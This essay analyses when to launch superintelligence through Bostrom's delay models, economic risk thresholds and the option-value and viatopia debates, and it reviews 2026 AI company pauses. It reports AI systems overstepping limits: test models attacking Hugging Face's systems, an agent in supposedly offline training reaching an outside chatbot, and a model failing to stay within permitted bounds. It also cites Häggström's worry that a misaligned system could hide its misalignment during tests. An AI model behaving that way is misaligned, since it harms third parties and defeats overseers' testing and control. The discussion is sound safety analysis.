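Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the delay into the time until somebody has the capability and a deliberate pause before wide deployment. He expects safety research to progress at different speeds in the two periods. Until the capability exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. During the pause, they can experiment on the real system and use it in their research. He assumes very fast progress for the first weeks or months of the pause, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

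An invented case shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the capability arrives, then falls at a rate of 90% a year for four months, 50% a year for the next twelve months, and 5% a year after that. In the basic model without discounting, the developer should launch once the risk falls below a threshold, which is 1% in the first period, 3.4% in the second and 32% in the third. The risk is about 9% after four months and 5% after sixteen, so it stays above the threshold until the third period begins. The best pause is therefore sixteen months. About 3% of people die during it, but the chance that a person now alive sees a successful launch rises from 80% to 92%.

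The same numbers show why Bostrom favours speed before the capability arrives. An extra year of research at that stage, with progress of 5% a year, would remove only a twentieth of the risk remaining at launch, or about a quarter of a percentage point, while 2.5% of the population would die. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the capability is due in five years, and the best plan is to hurry and launch after only 1.3 years, including a pause.

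This advice assumes that a developer who has raced to the capability can still stop and will learn just as much during the pause. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another. That lead is too short for any one of them to pause alone for sixteen months. If several could not pause together either, racing would have given up the earlier safety research without securing the later, more productive research.

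The death rate during the pause also matters. If systems just short of AGI spread biological weapons or provoked a war, more people would die in each month of waiting. A medical breakthrough would reduce deaths. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it would weaken the main reason for hurrying.

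### Choosing a policy instead of a date

All these models fix the launch date in advance. In a further model, Bostrom lets the developer test the system during the pause and decide after each result whether to launch. At first the developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Safety work reduces the risk over time, and the developer tests the system each time the risk has fallen by a fifth since the previous test. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r.

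The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% when the first test takes place. If the system passes, the developer should give more weight to the lower risk levels, and the average drops to 24%. If it fails, the average rises to 64%. A second pass, after another round of safety work, would bring the average down to 13%, compared with 32% after the same work with no tests. The tests are crude: they easily identify a system with a 95% risk, but it would take many of them to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time.

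Bostrom works backwards from the last possible decision to find the best response to every sequence of test results. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. If the system was not very dangerous to begin with, the launch usually comes within a year or two. Testing increases expected value in his scenarios through a form of quasi-option value, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by making it safer.

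The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't cheat on tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay critical of Bostrom's paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its misalignment. If the most dangerous systems could recognise a test and behave well during it, they would pass as often as safe ones. A developer who relied on the model would then become more confident with every pass and launch too soon.

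### Who benefits from an early launch

Using the average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict between people who expect to live for different lengths of time. If the risk of a failed launch is 50% and falls by 5% a year, and there is no discounting, someone who expects to live another ten years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects another sixty should want to wait about fifteen years. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

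Prioritarian moral views give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching superintelligence earlier, since an earlier launch tends to benefit the old, the sick and the poor. The main exception is the view that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from further years. On that view the young matter more, because they could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

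### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom gave far more weight to this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose 1% of its future, about the same expected loss as launching earlier with one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

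On this view the deaths of individuals hardly limit the delay, since new people replace those who die. What limits it is the chance that a war, a pandemic or something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch itself. If the background hazard is b per year, the probability that humanity survives both is

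e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))

The overall chance of survival is highest if superintelligence is launched when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a proportional rate of b, the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose the chance of a safe launch is 80% and another year of research would raise it to 80.8%, a proportional increase of 1%. Waiting that year is worthwhile if the risk of extinction from other causes during the year is below 1%.

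When the launch risk falls at a steady rate r, the condition becomes p* = b/(b + r), where b is humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes. This is Bostrom's threshold with b in place of the individual's yearly risk of death, and it assumes no risk after a successful launch. Suppose b is 0.07%, roughly what Ord's estimates leave for dangers other than AI. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, humanity should wait 70 years, until the risk is 1.3%. Under Bostrom's individual threshold, the launch would come after 8.8 years, at a risk of 32%. If b were ten times higher, the best delay would be 28 years and the risk at launch 12%.

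Counting future generations does not rule out every risky launch. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also points out that selfish actors should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so sharing safety techniques could sometimes do harm. For instance, a ruler who cares only about living longer might refuse to launch at a 50% risk of extinction but go ahead at 30%. A technique that cut the risk from 50% to 30% would then expose everyone to a 30% chance of extinction that they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a time.

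Most people probably care about both themselves and later generations, and even modest concern for those generations changes the answer a good deal. In the 8.8-year example, life expectancy falls slowly as the launch is delayed past its best date. People willing to give up a tenth of their 774-year life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16% instead of 32%. The methods of combining moral theories discussed earlier address how much weight each view deserves.

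### Trading extinction risk for growth

Economists who study the same choice usually treat the benefit of AI as higher consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant risk of extinction every year. Let g be the growth rate with the AI, δ the yearly risk, and V the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of running the AI increases consumption in all later years by a proportion g, and has a chance δ of ending them all. The planner should therefore stop when

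g = δ × V

V rises as people get richer, much as safety becomes more worth paying for in Aschenbrenner's model. Suppose growth is 10%, the yearly risk is 1%, and V is 6 today. The planner should stop when V reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, V takes 40 years to get there, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, V takes only four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is 4%. Jones also found that the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, which helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds are so high.

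Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start by breaking the probability of catastrophe into steps. Let p₁ be the chance that somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, and p₂ the chance that it then takes over society's main decisions. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃. If they are right at first, there is a chance p₄ that nobody can correct them when a flaw appears later. The probability of doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

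p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With each of the four at 50%, it is about 19%. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept, and make no forecast of their own. They assume growth of 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge. The table shows their results for a takeover that raises growth to 30%, with a discount rate of 3%. The middle column gives the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction. The last column gives the earliest extinction date the planner would accept in a different bet, where extinction is certain but comes later.

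| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their calculated probability is 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The acceptable risk falls sharply when risk aversion exceeds 1 because well-being then has an upper limit, however much people consume. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of individual behaviour. But the result depends just as much on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. Their figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people then already enjoy over 99% of the greatest possible well-being, so 30% growth can add almost nothing. If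 today's consumption were only 50 times that level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

In the last column, a planner who rejects a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would accept certain extinction in 196 years, because discounting at 3% gives all the years after that less than 0.3% of the total weight. Someone who cared equally about every generation would find this planner reckless. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. This conclusion depends less on their assumptions than the exact thresholds do, since even a planner with low risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger.

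### The dispute over Bostrom's approach

Häggström objects that Bostrom published the calculation for people now alive and left the one for future generations until later, though he regards the danger as urgent. He fears policymakers will take the results as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view. In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a moral parliament, and that it helps to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments in practice spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't mean those citizens don't care whether anybody comes after them.

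A second objection is that existing people would not want to take such a large risk themselves. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people do accept dangerous operations when they are ill. But if he is right, Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion is far too small. For a choice between 40 years of life and 1,400, Bostrom's usual value of γ lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%, and the highest value he tests lowers it to 90%.

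The life-expectancy models also leave out how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A 32% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a plan that is certain to kill 32% of people, chosen at random, so that the rest can live for centuries. Most people would call that plan mass murder. Yet it would leave survivors to have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the 32% risk to everyone is worse. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He adds that the plan creates a gross inequality between those who die and those who live for centuries.

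Finally, a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A majority vote would still force the operation on some people who had refused it, and on Bostrom's own model many of them might be people with many years left to live. At a risk of 50%, people with ten years left would have reason to vote for a launch today, while those with sixty years left would have reason to vote against it.

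## The argument for keeping humanity's options open

A vote on launching superintelligence would be decided by what people want now, and they may be badly mistaken about what is worth wanting. Because of this possibility, Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk recommends a general policy of preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He argued that this has great option value if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.

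### The premises

His argument has three premises:

1. We are deeply unsure what is ultimately valuable.
2. Later people can know better.
3. They will be willing and able to act on what they know.

It concludes that we should survive and avoid commitments that would tie their hands.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, modelled whether it would be good for a civilisation like ours to spread through space along with its farmed and wild animals. They found that it would be if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but not if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a person on the first scale and a hundredth on the second, which is enough for the suffering of vast numbers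 of small animals to outweigh human happiness. Nobody knows whether either scale is right.

The first of the argument's two uses is to support preventing extinction. Even someone who suspects that the future will be bad has a reason to keep humanity going, because people can still choose to end civilisation later, but nobody can reverse extinction.

The argument for keeping options open also supports delaying lock-in. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that seized the unclaimed resources of the solar system could gain a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and then dominate everyone else without fighting. It suggests postponing large-scale resource extraction and space settlement to keep options open.

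Preventing extinction to keep options open makes sense only if later people would notice that their own civilisation was doing harm and stop it. The case for delaying lock-in depends on a weaker assumption, that later people would choose better than we would among the futures still available.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a period in which humanity would choose its future, which Ord calls the Long Reflection. In the passage of *The Precipice* that introduces the idea, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that once humanity has made itself safe from existential catastrophe, it can take its time to consider which of the possible futures would best fulfil its potential. In MacAskill's version, as *The long reflection as the great stagnation* describes it, people avoid all irreversible decisions until they have worked out what to do.

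Early discussions imagined this might take tens of thousands of years. For a civilisation that could last a billion years, that would be a short delay, worth accepting for a better choice, provided the period was safe.

### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general goal, viatopia, which he describes in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). Viatopia is a halfway stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers should climb for a better view, even before they know where to go. A long reflection is one form viatopia could take, though he no longer assumes that the reflection has to last long, because superintelligent systems could do a great deal of thinking in a short time.

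His exact definition is that a society is a viatopia if

expected value of the society ≥ ½ × value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome

"Best feasible" again means the 99.99th percentile, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. An outcome is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a good result can't make up for a dictator's seizure of power may deny that a history with both is near-best.

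This is a demanding standard. The earlier illustration assumed an 80% chance of survival, with flourishing at 10%, so the future's expected value was 8% of the best feasible future's. People in that world would have to raise this expected value about sixfold to reach viatopia.

The exact definition of viatopia does not require open options, which count only so far as they raise expected value. MacAskill's earlier description, which *Outdated version why viatopia is important* quotes, did include them, along with very low existential risk and room for many moral views. Under the exact definition, a society that had irrevocably committed itself to a future worth 60% of the best would be a viatopia, but a free and open society with a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of a worthless one would not.

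The definition also allows a lot of danger. A society with a 75% chance of the best future and a 25% chance of one as bad as the best is good scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it just qualifies. MacAskill offers another version for people who doubt that value can be measured on a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version would rule the gamble out, and it seems a better target even for people who think value can be measured.

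To describe viatopia without knowing the destination, MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, are things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. MacAskill suggests that the equivalents for a society might include:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
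- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society also needs to be able to choose its direction. He therefore adds that its options should stay open, its people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win debates, and decision procedures should help people get what they value. Finally, the society should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

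MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopian planning, which picks an ideal final society and aims for it. Past utopias often look dreadful to later readers, and he expects ours would too. He also contrasts it with the philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which tackles the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. If rapid AI progress would cure diseases but leave less time to build trust between governments, a piecemeal planner might choose the cures and damage humanity's long-term prospects.

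Readers of the essay questioned both contrasts. One pointed out that piecemeal planners would probably pursue the same primary goods, and asked where the advice would differ. It would differ on the choice between faster cures and slower, safer progress, but the two approaches may well agree on scientific knowledge or avoiding war. Another reader, David Mathers, asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than we have been at describing utopia. The list of primary goods is a partial answer, since we don't need to know the purpose of life to know that war usually makes it harder to achieve. This answer is weaker for the conditions about steering. As the researcher Wei Dai noted in the same discussion, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning.

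### Whether later people will know better

Later generations will almost certainly know more facts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to have a better idea of what space settlement would be like, and they could be better at reasoning too. It is harder to predict whether they will know more about morality.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to see accurately what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a global dictator might do so, but the essay expresses doubt.

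People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but this may be because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a hospital. With advanced technology, the first might want to turn minds towards continuous bliss, with hardly any desires left, which the second might regard as a disaster. People may also agree because they have done little moral reflection so far, so small differences in how they reason have not yet produced large disagreements. Superintelligent advisers could let each person simulate millions of years of thought, but if people start reasoning in different directions, this would mainly move their views further apart.

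Past moral progress may not continue either. Forethought points out that we judge it by modern values, so it's unsurprising that modern values come out ahead. Trade and pressure from the powerful may also have led countries to share some values. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. Movements against discrimination succeeded partly because their members could protest and go on strike, but chickens can't do this, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

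This weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. Later people could avoid many of our mistakes without agreeing on everything, and correcting factual errors might be enough to settle some moral disputes. The harder problem is that the people who come to understand more may not be the ones in power.

### Options that nobody uses

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* challenges the option value argument for preventing extinction. The essay's main concern is s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People in a dreadful future are unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and agree to end it. If they were, their world would probably not have become so dreadful.

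Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the futures in which humanity survives are bad, and that later decision-makers would correct a tenth of those. Keeping the option to correct them would then reduce the share of bad futures by 3 percentage points, to 27%.

Wise and well-coordinated decision-makers can correct a bad future only if they are in charge in it, and they may be in charge much less often in bad futures than overall. Suppose that 30% of surviving futures are bad, and that such decision-makers are in charge in 60% of all surviving futures. If they were equally common in good and bad futures, they would correct 18 of the 30 percentage points. But if they are in charge in about 81% of the good futures and only 10% of the bad ones, the overall figure is still 60%, and they correct only 3 points.

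Suppose a good future is worth 100, a bad one −100, and extinction or a deliberate end to civilisation 0. Without the option, survival is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. With it, survival is worth 43. The option therefore adds little for an optimist, who already considers survival worth having. For a pessimist who thinks that 60% of surviving futures are bad, survival is worth −20 without the option and −14 with it. The option would raise that value to at least zero only if later people corrected at least a third of the bad futures.

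Even three points may be an overestimate, because the bad futures that people manage to correct are probably the mildest ones. If those were worth −20 instead of −100, correcting them would add only 0.6 points to the value of survival.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reached a similar conclusion about space settlement. To refuse to settle space for moral reasons, later people would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what settlement would bring, and the will to forgo the profits. They would also have to coordinate well enough to stop any single group from going ahead. A little progress on each requirement achieves nothing, because people have to pass a threshold on all of them. And people who passed every threshold would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway.

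Brauner and Grosse-Holz still found some value in the option. In their model, it was worth 0.07 when the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If that range describes a bell curve centred on zero, perfect decision-makers who stopped every bad future and no good one would add about 0.22. The modelled option is therefore worth roughly a third of the ideal one, which is more than the invented example allows.

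The same essay quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes about the priorities of people most concerned with preventing suffering. He argues that leaving moral questions to careful, compassionate descendants ensures that people act on these priorities only where they are needed least. He thinks most future suffering is likely to come from events that pass a point of no return. But he also accepts that option value makes preventing extinction a good deal more important. Some risks of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and later people might learn something that changes their view of those risks.

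Human control would not guarantee that the option is used well either. One reader of the essay wrote that many people have values he finds horrifying, such as a belief in harsh retribution. He thought the argument works best when the options kept open are his own, since humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what he would.

### What happens if humanity does not survive

A pessimist about humanity's future may still have reason to prevent extinction. The discussion so far has given extinction a value of zero, but something else might take humanity's place. In MacAskill's estimates, this possibility reduced the value of survival for someone who expects humans to do well, but it can increase that value for a pessimist.

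Suppose the pessimist, who values survival at −14, puts a value of −60 on another civilisation or a misaligned AI settling this part of the cosmos after human extinction. If the chance of that is 50%, extinction is worth −30, so survival is better by 16. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect replacements to be worse by our standards because those standards probably depend partly on human culture and human brains. That guess is reasonable for a misaligned AI but much shakier for aliens.

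They also argue that efforts to prevent extinction tend to have other good effects. Preparing for a pandemic that could kill everyone also helps against one that would kill hundreds of millions and leave a poorer, more warlike world to develop advanced AI. They roughly estimate that preventing such lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. They exclude risks from AI here, because misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a disaster from which humanity recovers.

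They conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. The conclusion rests mostly on the likely values of future people and on these side effects, and only modestly on option value.

### Whether anyone could hold a long reflection

A long reflection needs everyone to refrain from irreversible actions. If a hundred groups could launch a space settlement, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any year, one of them would end the reflection after about ten years on average. For the reflection to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, each group's yearly chance would have to be about one in a million.

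Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be that reliable, so some authority would probably have to watch every group and stop any that tried to leave. It would need to hold enormous power for as long as the reflection lasted, and might come to prefer that the reflection never ended. People who wanted to change their own minds or bodies irreversibly would also have to wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or use it to find the best future, and calls the idea untenable unless these questions have good answers.

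A much shorter pause would partly answer this objection. If AI systems compressed the necessary thinking into three years, the pause would have about a 74% chance of holding even if each group still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it each year. But speed would not help people who reason badly. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the proposal treats lack of time to think as humanity's main problem. According to the paper, humans themselves are unsafe builders or overseers of powerful AI, and even well-aligned AI advisers would probably not fix this.

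### Terrible options and permanent commitments

Keeping options open also leaves people free to choose terrible ones, such as filling other star systems with suffering. MacAskill's list therefore includes some closure, in the form of enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the institutions of viatopia.

Quasi-option value is never negative if the later chooser has the same aims as the earlier one. But our descendants may have different aims, so leaving a choice to them can be worse than making it now.

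Suppose that two permanent arrangements for governing space are possible. One is worth 100 and the other 0, and nobody yet knows which is which. A compromise is worth 60 either way. If later people would pick the right arrangement 80% of the time, waiting is worth 80 and governments should wait. If they would do no better than toss a coin, waiting is worth 50 and governments should adopt the compromise now. If they would be right 80% of the time, but there is a probability h that a tyrant takes over first and brings about a future worth −100, waiting is worth

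(1 − h) × 80 − h × 100 = 80 − 180h

This is better than the compromise only if h is below about 11%.

Some good arrangements deserve to be made permanent even though something better might turn up later. A ban on creating minds in order to torture them is a plausible example, because almost every moral view supports it and hardly any good future depends on breaking it. But earlier generations felt just as certain about arrangements we now find appalling, and many would gladly have made their established church permanent. A ban on something nearly everyone regards as terrible seems safer than a rule about how people should live, because it leaves more good futures available if its authors are wrong.

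One reader of MacAskill's essay in Forethought's newsletter suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down", with no final answer even after aeons. That would protect against a confident mistake, but a society that never committed resources to anything irreversible would never use the options it had preserved, and the value of those options comes from what people eventually do with them.

### The version that survives

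The argument adds modestly to the case for preventing extinction, which has to rest mainly on other grounds. It should not persuade a committed pessimist by itself. It matters more for someone who thinks the future is about as likely to be good as bad, because even a small additional reason can then decide the question.

The argument for delaying lock-in holds up better. Gloor worries that events will pass a point of no return before compassionate people can influence them, and delaying lock-in postpones that point while such people still have some power. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the same essay, gives early space settlement as an example. If groups leave before they have reflected together, the distances between them could later make it very hard to coordinate on preventing suffering, or on anything else.

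Delay also does not require every powerful person to be good. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a near-best future is for some people to converge on the right values and then trade with the rest. Suppose a tenth of those with power care about the welfare of digital minds and the others are indifferent. The minority could offer the others extra resources in return for treating digital minds humanely, and the others would lose little by accepting. A single ruler who already had everything he wanted would have no reason to make such a bargain. Mathers remarked that MacAskill's list of conditions omits concentration of power or wealth, even though a delay is worth much less if one group gains control during it.

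This is close to what Bostrom originally wrote. He wanted humanity to improve its ability to steer as well as preserve it. In the invented example, if later people corrected a fifth of bad futures instead of a tenth, that would remove another three percentage points, doubling the option's value. If governments agreed to leave the ownership of other star systems undecided for thirty years, they would be following only half of his advice. They would also need to keep power divided during that time, or whoever was strongest at the end would make the choice.

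## Whether an option to stop AI development can be kept and used

During 2026 several AI companies stopped part of their work for safety reasons, and most of that work has since restarted. This is some evidence on whether stopping is a real option for them. It is a real option only if someone has the right to stop the work, can afford to, and would do so when the results are bad.

### Company promises

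Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

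The developer's table gives this exception some support, because full speed scores 60 and tested stages only 30 when a rival is close behind. But the exception probably covers most of the situations Anthropic will face. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic denies that its commitment to safety has changed. It argues that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

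OpenAI still has a rule that can require it to slow down. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends what to do, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The decision to stop therefore rests mainly with people whose business would suffer from stopping. They can also change the rule. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

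### What OpenAI stopped

In July, OpenAI models under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the July attack.

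OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and resumed them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company launched Astra in September.

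The company can easily reverse a pause like this, because it keeps its chips, data and half-trained model and loses mainly time. The attack on Hugging Face was not reversible, and it had already happened when the pause began. Stopping after an incident is a sound policy only if people can recover from the first serious incident. The slowdown of Astra had a better trigger, a test result that came before the model had done any damage.

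The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that these models would train without internet access until the company considered its safeguards adequate.

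This is close to what the theory of option value recommends, because the company waited, learned something, and went ahead in a different way. But OpenAI alone decided that it had learned enough, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

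OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it did so because the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do during internal safety tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI later released a successor, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra let OpenAI keep open the choice of whether to release that version, but development of the series continued.

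### What a company can afford

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had brought great cost and delays, and that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

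Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced this. One day's trading is weak evidence, because prices move for many reasons, but at least investors did not punish the company for the delay.

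A six-week delay matters when rivals are only a few months behind, but it has less effect on the overall speed of progress. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would produce about 77% more progress than the previous year.

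Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Anthropic's measures as experiments that the company does not present as permanent commitments. Anthropic's strategy also gives it a reason to keep them short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company can induce others to copy its safety practices and that this works best when the company is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence along with the race for safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practices are inadequate. A company that believes its influence depends on its lead expects to lose influence as well as revenue with each week it stops, so it may be least willing to stop when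 the race is closest.

### Pacing, pausing and moratoria

A joint agreement could remove much of this disadvantage. In July the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but Axios pointed out the next month that "pacing" is milder than "pausing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak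 ones available then. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

No company can gain that much time alone. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even the whole American industry might struggle to stop for two years without losing its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to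 believe AI could not be built safely.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July, Ord said he prefers a moratorium to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, while a moratorium remains until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Ord thinks a moratorium is the right default for superintelligence because humanity has not shown that it can build superintelligence safely or that anyone has the legitimate authority to do so.

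The difference matters most when governments are deadlocked. Suppose they review a ban every five years, and each time there is a 60% chance they agree to continue it, a 10% chance they agree to lift it, and a 30% chance they reach no agreement. A pause survives a review only if they agree to continue it, so it has a 13% chance of surviving four reviews. A moratorium also survives deadlock, so it has a 66% chance.

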